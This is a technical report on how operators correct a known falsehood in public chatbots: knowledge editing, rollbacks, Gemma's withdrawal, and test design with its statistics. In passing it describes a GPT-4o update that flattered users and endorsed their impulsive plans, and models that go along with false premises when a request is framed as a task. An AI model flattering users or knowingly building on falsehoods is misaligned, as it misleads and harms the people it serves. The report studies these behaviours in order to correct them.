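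The staged release is slow because rare faults show up only after many answers. If the new model makes a serious new mistake in one answer out of 10,000, and the service gives a million answers a day, releasing the model to 1% of users first will expose about one such mistake a day. Staff need to see several before they notice a pattern. Widening the release sooner would reveal the fault faster but expose more people to it. Tests before release help but don't replace this step. For example, Anthropic's line limiting the length of Claude's answers got through several weeks of internal testing in 2026.

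An operator with 200 corrections a month can't repeat this process for each one. Sutradhar and Roger point out that every set of facts needs its own fine-tuning run. Doing 200 separate runs would produce 200 models that nobody had tested together. It makes more sense to collect the corrections and train them into the next version, along with everything else that has changed.

Batching corrections saves work but delays them. If the operator releases a version every 60 days and closes the training set 30 days before each release, a correction waits between 30 and 90 days, or 60 on average. The wait is longest for a correction that arrives just after the training set closes. Until the new version is released, the prompt line, filter or store entry has to keep correcting the error, as Anthropic's prompt line about Trump's election apparently did.

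### Editing one fact

Knowledge editing promises to replace the training run with a calculation that takes seconds. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer includes a feed-forward block. The block turns the model's current state into a long list of numbers, $k$, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, $W$:

$$v = Wk$$

Researchers call $k$ a key because it represents the pattern the block has recognised, such as the name of a firm, and $v$ a value because it carries the information the block adds to the answer. To edit a fact, they change $W$ so that the same key produces a different value.

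Researchers first have to find the block to edit. In a method called causal tracing, they run the model on the question, then again with the subject's name scrambled so that the model no longer gives the answer. They copy internal states from the first run into the second, one at a time, and note which ones restore the answer. In early GPT models, these states came mainly from feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

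Next they find the new value, $v_{\text{new}}$, by leaving the weights alone and adjusting the block's output until the model answers "Tom Osei". The original output is $v_{\text{old}}$.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, then calculates the new matrix. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, give the formula as

$$W' = W + (v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

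Here $k_*$ is the key for Marsh Lane Freight, and $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, which measures how often the model uses each direction. This change disturbs the block's output on ordinary text less than any other change that gives the key its new value.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with two numbers per key, where a real model has thousands. Let the first number respond to any company and the second to Marsh Lane Freight alone. The firm's key is then $(2, 1)$, and the key for any other company, including Marsh Lane Foods, is $(2, 0)$. Let the two numbers in a value stand for a push towards "Reeve" and a push towards "Osei". The old matrix gives the firm the value $(3, 0)$, and staff want $(0, 3)$:

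$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}}=\begin{pmatrix}-3\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

Companies are common in ordinary text, so let $C$ have 16 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.125,\ 1)$, and the denominator is $2 \times 0.125 + 1 \times 1 = 1.25$. The fraction comes to $(0.1,\ 0.8)$, and the new matrix is

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}-0.3&0.6\\0.3&2.4\end{pmatrix}$$

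Multiplying the new matrix by $(2, 1)$ gives $(0, 3)$, so the firm now points to Osei. But multiplying it by $(2, 0)$ gives $(-0.6,\ 0.6)$, where the old matrix gave zero. The edit also pushes every other company towards Osei, 20% as strongly as it pushes the firm. Without $C$ in the formula, that figure would have been 80%. In a real model, unrelated subjects usually overlap much less than this, but similar ones may overlap enough to matter.

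MEMIT, a successor from the same group, edits many facts at once. It puts their keys in the columns of a matrix $K$ and the missing parts of their values, $V - WK$, in a matrix $R$. The change is

$$\Delta = RK^\top(\lambda C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

$\lambda$ sets how heavily the method weights ordinary text relative to the new facts. For a single fact, the change is slightly weaker than ROME's. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the freight firm's value would move 96% of the way to its target. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

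AlphaEdit adds a constraint to protect other facts. It collects the keys of knowledge that should stay the same in a matrix $K_0$, and builds a projection $P$ that removes every direction those keys use, so that $PK_0 = 0$. It then calculates a change of the form $\Delta P$, which gives

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In the example, $K_0$ contains the key $(2, 0)$, so $P$ discards the first number and keeps the second. The new matrix has a 3 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. The freight firm gets $(0, 3)$, and Marsh Lane Foods gets exactly zero, as before. A real model uses nearly every direction at least a little, so AlphaEdit treats the least-used ones as free to change. It protects only knowledge that resembles its sample.

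A fourth method, MEND, trains a small extra network to convert an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more precise one. It doesn't locate the fact in the model.

### The flaw in the older tests

For some years these methods seemed to work almost perfectly. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests under conditions closer to real use and reported much lower scores. The table shows the share of successful edits on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with each edit applied separately to the original model.

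| Method | Older scoring, ZsRE questions | Free answers, ZsRE questions | Free answers, QAEdit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.4% | 74.1% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 95.0% | 68.5% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 96.7% | 28.8% | 33.3% |

ZsRE is a standard question set in model editing. Yang and colleagues built QAEdit from three collections of general-knowledge questions and scored only the questions that the model had answered wrongly before the edit. Six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on QAEdit.

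The older scoring used teacher forcing, in which testers fed the model the right words as it went along. If the right answer is "Tom Osei" and the model's first word is "Ann", the tester records one mistake, replaces "Ann" with "Tom" and asks for the next word. The model then writes "Osei" and scores 50%, although without the replacement a user would have read "Ann Reeve".

The older tests also stopped the model once its answer was as long as the right one, which hid whatever came next. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Other edited models repeated the right name over and over.

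Cutting the answer short inflated scores more than feeding in the right words (teacher forcing). Yang and colleagues tested ROME on a newer Llama model, with instructions before the question. Removing teacher forcing lowered its score from 93.0% to 85.1%. Under a stricter marking method, letting the model decide when to stop lowered the score from 78.3% to 55.6%. The totals therefore overstate how serious some of the failures are, because a user who reads "Tom Osei Tom Osei" still gets the right name, though no operator would release a model that writes like that.

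Results on software are more encouraging. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired models that wrote code for outdated versions of programming libraries. A model might keep passing a setting that a newer version had removed. A computer can check this kind of outdated fact by running the program. Their method, ASTRA, raised the share of working programs from 20.1% to 66.7%, compared with 48.4% for the best competing method, and took 2.7 seconds per repair. The three models had between one and nine billion parameters, and the smallest had the most side effects.

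Gu and colleagues also found a weakness in locating a fact before editing it, because the units that contribute most to an error may be poor places to correct it. They ranked the model's individual units by how much each contributed to the error and, separately, by how well each could carry the repair. The top groups in the two rankings overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means identical.

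### Facts that depend on the edited fact

When Osei takes over, the chatbot's answers about which company he runs and who succeeded Reeve must also change, but it should still name Reeve as the founder. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. An edit made through the key for "Marsh Lane Freight" has no obvious way to affect the answer to a question that mentions only Osei, because his name produces a different key.

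Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, included questions that need the edited fact as one step in a chain. An example would be "Where did the head of Marsh Lane Freight go to school?" They made a long series of factual edits to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and then let it answer freely. With their own method, GLIME, it answered 83.0% of direct questions correctly but only 18.4% of chained ones. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 60.4% and 7.9%. Chained questions are hard for small models even without edits, so editing doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, a model that answers "Who runs the firm?" correctly after an edit may fail when a user asks a less direct question.

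Synthetic documents handle ripple effects better because staff can write the consequences into them. Slocum and colleagues included consequences in their original description for this reason.

### Thousands of edits in a row

New falsehoods keep appearing, so an operator would have to edit the same model repeatedly. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence to three models with seven or eight billion parameters. ROME and MEMIT ended with success rates of 0.2% or less, and MEND with zero. A restrained form of fine-tuning did best, at 23 to 53%, but it destroyed most of the models' unrelated knowledge. Later edits also erased earlier ones. Combining all 1,000 facts into a single MEMIT update raised its success rate, but the rate stayed below 30%.

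Liu and colleagues traced the collapse to the size of the weights. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix, they proved that each edit changes the squared size of the matrix by

$$\lVert W_n\rVert^2-\lVert W_{n-1}\rVert^2=\frac{\lVert v_{\text{new}}\rVert^2-\lVert v_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{\lVert k_*\rVert^2}$$

New values tend to be larger than the ones they replace, so the matrix grows. A larger matrix leads to larger new values at the next edit, and the growth becomes exponential. If each edit increased the matrix's squared size by only 0.5%, 1,000 edits would multiply that squared size by about 147. The layers above would then receive far stronger signals than any they received in training.

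Their remedy, norm anchors, takes one extra line of code. Before each edit, it rescales the new value to a standard length, which the researchers measure on the unedited model. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, MEMIT collapsed after about 400 edits without the anchor and 1,500 with it. AlphaEdit lasted about 4,000 edits without the anchor and more than 20,000 with it. The anchor did not weaken single edits much.

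*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why another technique, lifelong normalisation, also prevents collapse. It keeps a running average of the signals that drive the edits, subtracts that average from each new signal, and scales the result by the signals' usual spread. This removes the push that all edits share, which would otherwise build up, and leaves the part specific to each fact. Successive changes then point in nearly unrelated directions, so they seldom overwrite each other. Early edits also help later ones by improving the running average. When Ma and colleagues removed normalisation from their StableEdit method and tested it on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the model scored the same as it would have unedited.

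*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to choose which layers to change for each fact, and changes about half of the available layers per edit. It tended to choose layers 20 and 24 for facts about musicians, and layers 14 and 15 for facts about diseases. GLIME instead combines each edit with general examples of good and bad answers, rehearses a few earlier edits, and blocks changes in directions that earlier edits used.

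The table compares the four methods on ZsRE questions, using Llama models with eight billion parameters.

| Source | Method | Edits | Direct questions right | Rewordings right | Unrelated questions right (before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Norm anchors | 19,086 | 93.2% | 88.3% | 32.2% (32.1%) |
| Ma and colleagues | StableEdit | 20,000 | 90.6% | 88.4% | 48.2% (38.9%) |
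| Wang and colleagues | HiEdit | 8,000 | 82.1% | 80.0% | 48.4% (38.6%) |
| Jung and colleagues | GLIME, fed the right words | 743 | 91.5% | 89.1% | 32.4% (not reported) |
| Jung and colleagues | GLIME, free answers | 743 | 67.0% | 59.8% | 13.3% (not reported) |

The last two rows describe the same edited model, whose score on direct questions falls by almost 25 points when it has to answer without help. The first three papers follow the field's usual scoring, so their figures probably also overstate what a user would see. HiEdit's score on another question set also fell from 66.5% to 31.7% under stricter marking.

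The column on unrelated questions can also be misleading. Two of the scores rise after editing, perhaps because the edited models have picked up the short answer format that the test rewards. On CounterFact, a harder set that checks facts close to the edited ones, norm anchors produced the right new answer 98.0% of the time, but the score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged fell from 89.8% to 60.4%. Marsh Lane Foods is the kind of neighbour that this damage would affect.

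Even so, progress since 2025 has been large. Ma and colleagues made 500,000 edits to the same type of Llama model, and it still scored 72.4% on direct questions and 66.9% on reworded versions. Each edit took about a tenth of a second in their speed test, compared with six seconds for AlphaEdit.

### Editing in public chatbots

It is unclear whether any leading AI company edits the models behind its public chatbot. The papers on repeated edits used models with six to nine billion parameters, and AlphaEdit did poorly on the 70-billion-parameter model, which is not encouraging. Jung and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether their method works on much larger models, or on models that send each token through only some of their parts.

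In the 21-day example, editing would save only about four days by replacing the fine-tuning run and its documents with a calculation of a few seconds. The 17 days of regression tests and staged release would still be needed, because an edited model is a new model and a fault in it can reach every customer. Editing makes more sense when an operator has thousands of small corrections and can test them as one batch. For a single urgent falsehood, adding an entry to the document store is faster and easier to undo.

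## Rolling back or withdrawing a model

Regression tests and a staged release took up 17 of the 21 days in the fine-tuning example. An operator can avoid most of that wait with a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version that the public has already used. Staff only need to know which update introduced the error, so they can roll back before they understand it. Chen and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers under time pressure favour quick measures such as rollback, possibly for this reason.

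### What staff restore

An update can change the weights, the system prompt, the search index, the filter settings or the software that runs the model. Staff should restore only the part that introduced the error, if they know which one it was. Putting back an old prompt or filter list takes minutes. Restoring an old search index removes any bad pages the crawler has picked up since, but it also brings back old copies of pages that publishers have since corrected. For example, if the trade directory had just replaced Ann Reeve's name with Tom Osei's, restoring last month's index would bring back the page with Reeve's name.

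Weights take longer to roll back because every group of servers holds its own copy in memory. Staff take one group out of use, load the old weights, check some answers and send that group a small share of users' questions. They repeat this with each group until no questions reach the faulty version. If they can switch a tenth of the servers at a time and each group takes two hours, the rollback takes 20 hours, and after 10 hours about half of users still get the faulty version. Spare servers shorten the process. Staff also have to delete stored answers from the faulty version. The restored model may still repeat the falsehood in ongoing conversations, because it reads the earlier wrong answer as part of the conversation.

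A rollback works only if the operator has kept the old weights along with the software, prompt and settings that went with them. Perhaps nobody has tested the old weights with a new prompt, and the combination can cause new faults. According to Anthropic, the prompt line that limited the length of Claude's answers in April 2026 hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

### What the older version gets wrong

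A rollback removes an error only if the earlier version lacked it. The older snapshot named Reeve about as often as the current model did, so a rollback would not help Osei. An older model is likely to be worse for outdated facts in general. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2025 the company moved the training cutoff of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, from November 2023 to June 2024. Rolling back past that update would have removed seven months of facts.

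Confusions that appear after an update are better candidates for rollback. Suppose the chatbot attributes Marsh Lane Foods' fine to Marsh Lane Freight in 40 of 100 answers, and last week's version did so in only 1. Restoring last week's version is probably the best quick correction, provided staff check what else the rollback would remove.

A rollback could undo many corrections. An operator that trains 200 corrections a month into its models and releases a version every 60 days would lose about 400 of them by returning to the previous version to fix one confusion. If staff had already removed the prompt lines and store entries that used to cover those 400 errors, the old falsehoods would return as the rollback spread. Keeping these mitigations in place, or at least ready to switch on, would be safer while the previous version is the fallback.

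Restoring a setting can also bring back the problem the change was meant to solve. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026 because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers, and presumably some of the long waits returned.

### The GPT-4o rollback, April 2025

The best-documented rollback of a public chatbot concerned behaviour, not false statements. An update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates:

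- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began to release the update, and it finished on Friday.
- Over the next two days, staff monitored early use and feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended.
- Late on Sunday night, they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
- On Monday 28 April, they began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours.
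- On Tuesday, chief executive Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and paying subscribers would follow, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports.

OpenAI doesn't date the first complaint, so outsiders can't calculate an exact time to correction. For free users it was at most about five days, because the update had been public for only that long. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's user tests looked good and it released the update.

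The prompt change came first because it could take effect while the servers were still running the new weights. OpenAI says it mitigated "much of the negative impact" but gives no measurement. The company has since added a sycophancy test to its release process, but it had none at the time and so lacked a standard way to confirm that the rollback had worked.

The rollback also removed the update's improvements. According to the release notes of 25 April, these included better decisions about when to save memories and stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics. OpenAI also lists "fresher data" among the changes it had been working into the update, so the older version may have had less information about recent events. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI said it was already testing further fixes.

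Once staff had decided to act, they could remove a known falsehood on the same timetable, because switching servers takes the same work whatever is wrong with the model. Deciding would probably take longer. Anyone who chatted with GPT-4o that weekend could notice the flattery, and social media users were soon mocking it, while few people ever ask about Marsh Lane Freight. Automatic monitoring wouldn't necessarily help. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini within a week because its monitors had detected a rise in content flags, but a wrong name is unlikely to cause such a rise.

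OpenAI also admitted in its account that it had until then used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress rather than to block releases. It promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a release in future.

### Anthropic's three faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) also deals with quality in general. The faults it describes were in the software and servers that ran the Claude models, not in their weights.

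One fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine load-balancing change then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Another fault gave high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

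The remaining fault, the most relevant to falsehoods, sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates before the software sampled one. If a model gave "Osei" a probability of 90% and "Reeve" most of the rest, a fault like this could make it write "Reeve" even though its weights were correct. Fine-tuning or editing the model would not have fixed the fault.

The last column of the table counts from 29 August because complaints spiked that day. That count is the closest available measure of time to correction, though some users had complained earlier.

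| Fault | Model | Began | Ended | Days from start | Days from 29 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | New routing rules on 4 September, in place everywhere by 18 September | 30 to 44 | 6 to 20 |
| Stray characters | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 August | 28 August | 3 | Already over |
| Stray characters | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September | 8 | 4 |
| Lost tokens | Haiku 3.5 | 25 August | Rollback on 4 September | 10 | 6 |
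| Lost tokens | Opus 3 | 25 August | Rollback on 12 September | 18 | 14 |

So the same fault lasted more than twice as long in one model as in another. Willison (2025) mentions a period of 56.5 hours for Opus 4 and 4.1, which probably corresponds to the three-day entry above. The end dates also depend on when a fault is considered resolved. On 9 September, Anthropic listed the routing fault on its status page as resolved on 4 September, although the new rules were still spreading to some servers.

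Anthropic rolled Sonnet 4 back as a precaution against the lost tokens without ever reproducing the fault in that model. Users would have waited longer if the team had needed to find the cause first. But a rollback can leave the cause in place, and Anthropic had already had trouble with a hidden bug. In December 2024 its engineers added a workaround for occasional lost tokens. They removed it on 26 August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying bug, but the removal exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. An operator that deletes its prompt line about Osei too early could likewise expose an error that the line was hiding.

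In all these cases, noticing and tracing the fault took most of the time. Later faults fit this pattern. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI accidentally shortened the Extended thinking setting for GPT-5.2, and it didn't restore the setting until 4 February, 25 days later. Anthropic's line about answer length lasted four days in April 2026, and the company removed it as soon as a broader set of tests showed the damage.

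### Google withdraws Gemma from AI Studio, autumn 2025

The Gemma case does involve a known falsehood. Gemma is Google's family of small models, whose weights anyone can download. Until the end of October 2025, people could also try them in AI Studio, Google's website for developers.

On 30 October, Blackburn (2025), a Republican US senator, wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Her letter quoted the question and Gemma's answer and gave evidence against the claim. The answer gave the wrong year for her campaign, and its links led to error pages and unrelated articles. She didn't specify which Gemma model she meant, but the letter gave Google enough information to start testing.

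Google announced on the night of Friday 31 October, about a day after the date of the letter, that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. The announcement did not mention Blackburn's complaint. According to a TechCrunch article reprinted in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (Blackburn, 2025), Google had seen reports of non-developers asking the model factual questions, and it kept Gemma available through the API. Google said it had not meant Gemma "for factual assistance or for consumers to use", as quoted in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (Nusca, 2025).

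Google's one-day response was fast, but it only removed a website's access to the model and did not change the model. Google had also heard of similar problems before, because the activist Robby Starbuck was already suing it over claims that he says Gemma and other Google models invented about him. Blackburn had raised his case at a Senate hearing on 29 October.

A rollback to an earlier Gemma would probably not have helped. When asked the same question about several Democratic senators, the model gave nearly identical answers, according to the Center for Data Innovation, which cited this to dispute Blackburn's charge of political bias. Correcting only the claim about Blackburn would therefore not have stopped the model from generating the same false story about other politicians.

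According to Blackburn, Google replied that such inventions are unavoidable in language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough to mitigate the risk. In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She also argued that Google knew how to prevent the invention, because Gemini, its main chatbot, did not make the allegation when asked the same question. She is right about the applications, but the comparison with Gemini is weaker, because Google can put search and filters around a chatbot on its own servers, and a developer who downloads Gemma can leave them out. Google could still have trained Gemma to admit ignorance more often, though that would have helped only people who downloaded the new version.

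### Copies that a correction doesn't reach

Businesses that use a model through the API can often choose a dated snapshot and stay with it. OpenAI offered GPT-4o both as dated snapshots and as chatgpt-4o-latest, which followed the version in ChatGPT. When it improved GPT-4o in March 2025, customers using chatgpt-4o-latest got the change at once, and OpenAI planned to bring it to a dated snapshot some weeks later. A business that stayed with an older snapshot would have avoided any new faults in the update but missed its corrections. Removing a model from the chatbot doesn't necessarily remove it from the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and announced no change to the API at that time.

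These copies can make up much of the remaining error. Suppose 80% of the questions about Marsh Lane Freight reach the corrected version, which names Reeve in 2% of its answers, and 20% reach old snapshots, which name her in 60%. The combined error rate is

$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 13.6\%$$

An operator that tested only its own chatbot would report 2%.

Customers also build new models from a faulty one. If the broker fine-tunes a model to write in its house style, nothing in that training concerns Osei, so the new model will probably still give the old name. A model trained on another model's answers can also learn the falsehood. The operator has to test each of these models separately, and can do so only if it runs them or the customer gives it access.

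Downloaded weights are the hardest to withdraw. In *Gemma 4*, its April 2026 announcement of a newer Gemma, Google reported more than 400 million downloads of the family and over 100,000 variants. Many of those downloads are probably repeats or no longer in use, but Google cannot replace the rest. Google also invited people in the announcement to try Gemma 4 in AI Studio, so its withdrawal of the family from that site did not last.

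An operator can send customers a notice that lists the affected versions, the question that produces the error and a line to add to their system prompts. The notice can reach API customers within a day, but it corrects nothing until they act on it. Developers who downloaded the weights may not have left contact details, so the operator would have to publish the notice. Like a published prompt, it should leave out the names of private people.

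A retirement date does more, because it moves even customers who ignore the notice. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. But retirement is slow. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. If a faulty snapshot were retired with 90 days' notice, some customers could keep getting the falsehood for three months after the chatbot's own users had stopped seeing it. The operator can claim to have corrected the error on all its own servers only after the snapshot is gone and its replacement has tested well.

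The operator of an open-weights model can publish a corrected release under a new version number. It can then say that a corrected version exists, but it can't accurately say that Gemma or any other downloadable model "no longer makes this claim", because the old files still produce the error. An accurate statement names the versions and the dates, for example: "We corrected this error in the chatbot and the current API model on 5 December 2026. Older snapshots may repeat it until we retire them on 5 March 2027, and copies downloaded before 5 December will not change."

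## Testing whether the correction holds

Someone has to test the new answers before the operator announces that it corrected the error about Marsh Lane Freight on 5 December. The test should include other questions that involve the same fact, not just repeats of "Who runs Marsh Lane Freight?", because a correction can work for that question and fail for the others. Preferably, the tester should not be the person who wrote the correction, who will tend to think of the same wordings again.

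### A test plan

| Questions | Example | Fault they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The reported question, repeated | "Who runs Marsh Lane Freight?" | The correction works only some of the time |
| Rewordings | "Who's the gaffer at Marsh Lane Freight?" | The correction fits only the reported wording |
| Other languages | The same question in Hindi or Polish | Search finds uncorrected pages in that language |
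| Long conversations | The same question after 20 turns about freight rates | The model has lost track of an instruction or sticks to an earlier answer |
| Questions that depend on the fact | "Which company does Tom Osei run?" | The correction did not reach the fact's consequences |
| Tasks that assume the falsehood | "Write a two-line invitation to Ann Reeve, head of Marsh Lane Freight." | The model goes along with the old name |
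| Control set of nearby true facts | "Who founded Marsh Lane Freight?" | The correction has damaged other answers |

Staff should ask these questions with search on and off, in each product, and on each version that customers can still use. Three products, two versions and two search settings make 12 combinations, so a test of 300 questions produces 3,600 answers. To save effort, staff can run the full test on the most used combination and a shorter one on the rest. A correction made through retrieval will probably fail with search off. It may still be worth having, but the operator then has to state that it applies only when the system searches.

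The tester records separately whether each answer contains the falsehood and whether it gives the right fact, because a refusal does neither. The model has to write the whole answer without help, because supplying the right words has inflated the scores of edited models. Staff should set the pass mark before they see any results.

### Tasks that assume the falsehood

A model can reject a false statement presented alone but still build on it when a user asks for a piece of work. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, call this correction suppression. They had Claude write 300 requests that each contained a false claim, then checked them by hand. One request was to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, but the car launched in 2012. They gave eight models each request on its own and then in up to ten versions with routine framing. The framing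 described who the user was and what the text was for, set a format or length, and included an instruction to leave out anything extra.

The models corrected 80 to 99% of the false claims when the requests had no framing. When the requests were framed, the models failed to correct between 19% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90% (GPT-5.1) of the claims they had corrected without framing. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the Tesla date at first, but wrote about a public debut in 2008 when the user mentioned a literature review and asked for exactly what they had outlined.

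These percentages overstate how often a single request fails, because a claim counted as suppressed if the model accepted it in any of the ten versions. In a separate test that used all the framing at once, six of the models stated 4% to 60% of the claims as fact. In the same test, describing the user and the purpose raised acceptance by less than half a percentage point on average, while a length limit raised it by 9 points and an instruction to add nothing extra raised it by 10.

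To find the mechanism, Chen and colleagues examined a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 134 claims that the model corrected without framing but accepted with it. At the words of the false claim, the model's internal state was almost identical in both cases, and it gave those words about the same probability, so the framing apparently had not hidden the error. But the early layers drew on the claim about 0.6 times as strongly with framing as without it, and by the middle layers the model's state had already moved towards doing the task. Later layers drew on the claim more than twice as strongly as without framing, but too late to change the answer.

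Similar internal states are weak evidence that a model recognises an error, because the same words tend to produce similar states anyway. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers calculated the average difference between the model's states when it corrected a claim and when it complied, then added that difference to its states at a middle layer. The model then corrected 58% of the claims, compared with 21% when they only instructed it to check facts. The change also cut its score on a general knowledge test from 78% to 61%, so an operator would be unlikely to want to use it as it stands. The larger commercial models may also work differently inside.

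A direct question therefore tests the model under the conditions in which it corrects falsehoods best. Staff could see 100 right answers to "Who runs Marsh Lane Freight?" while a user who asks for a short invitation with no comments gets a letter addressed to the wrong person. The newest models probably do better than these eight, but the weakness hasn't disappeared. Kelly and colleagues found in November 2026 that in 8% of the wrong answers in their test, the model had accepted a false premise or solved a familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given.

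Tasks also need their own marking rules. If the model addresses the invitation to Tom Osei without comment, the answer should pass because it misleads nobody. If the model addresses it to Reeve, the answer should fail, even if it adds that details may have changed. A second model can do most of this marking if it is given a description of the known error. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, the judge's marks matched human marks 93.5% of the time on whether the model had corrected the claim, in a sample of 200 answers.

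### How many clean answers are enough

After $n$ clean answers in a row, the 95% upper bound on the error rate $p$ is the rate at which such a run, whose chance is $(1-p)^n$, would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model gives n test answers without repeating the falsehood, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 30 clean answers the error rate could still be nearly 10%, and after 300 it could be 1%. An operator needs 3,000 clean answers to claim a rate below 0.1%.

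Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly researchers looked. The rule also applies to subgroups (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). If only 20 of the 300 clean answers were in Hindi, the falsehood could still appear in as many as 14% of Hindi answers.

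The usual formula for a standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives zero when a test finds no errors, so it can't measure the uncertainty that remains. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for small tests, including the Wilson interval. For 30 answers with no errors, that interval runs from 0 to 11%, which is slightly more cautious than the 10% upper limit from the $3/n$ rule.

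Requiring zero errors can also fail a good correction. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a test of 300 answers will have no errors only 22% of the time. With 2,000 answers, staff could allow up to 12 errors and still conclude that the rate is below 1%, and this correction would pass about four times in five.

Staff who repeat a small test until it comes out clean will fool themselves. If the true error rate is 2%, a single run of 100 answers has a 13% chance of containing no errors, but the chance of getting at least one clean run in five attempts is 51%. The operator should report every run on the same version, including the failures.

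### Why rewordings are not independent

The bound assumes that each answer is a fresh, independent draw. But if the model answers one wording correctly 29 times, the thirtieth try adds very little. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers per wording, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for answers that always agree. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5. Asking 10 wordings 30 times each gives 300 answers, which are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, so the upper bound is 14% instead of 1%. Asking 100 wordings three times each also gives 300 answers, but these are equivalent to 150 independent ones, so the bound is 2%.

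Results from different wordings overlap too, though usually less. Kelly and colleagues arranged their tasks in 136 families of four closely related questions. Among the top 12 models, the correlation between questions in a family was only 0.09 to 0.20. Most families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions, and in one family 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. For Marsh Lane Freight, the wording that produces errors might be the one that uses "gaffer".

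This pattern helps explain why the top five models scored 96 to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% when all 16 answers in a family had to be right. If every answer were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and repeating an easier wording would never expose those errors. The other half came from questions that a model got wrong only sometimes, so testers also need some repeats. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had already gotten wrong, so an ordinary fact may show a smaller gap.

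Translations of the same question are not fully independent tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed a set of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The standard error was 1.88 times as large as it would have been for 2,500 independent questions, so the set gave about as much precision as 700 independent questions. For two sets in which several questions were about the same passage of text, the ratios were 1.10 and 3.05.

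Staff cannot estimate $\rho$ from a run with no errors. They can estimate it from tests run before the correction, when errors were common, if they assume that the correlation has stayed about the same. They should leave the randomness setting unchanged, because although lowering it makes repeated answers agree more, it also changes the behaviour under test, and Miller shows that it can make the overall estimate less precise.

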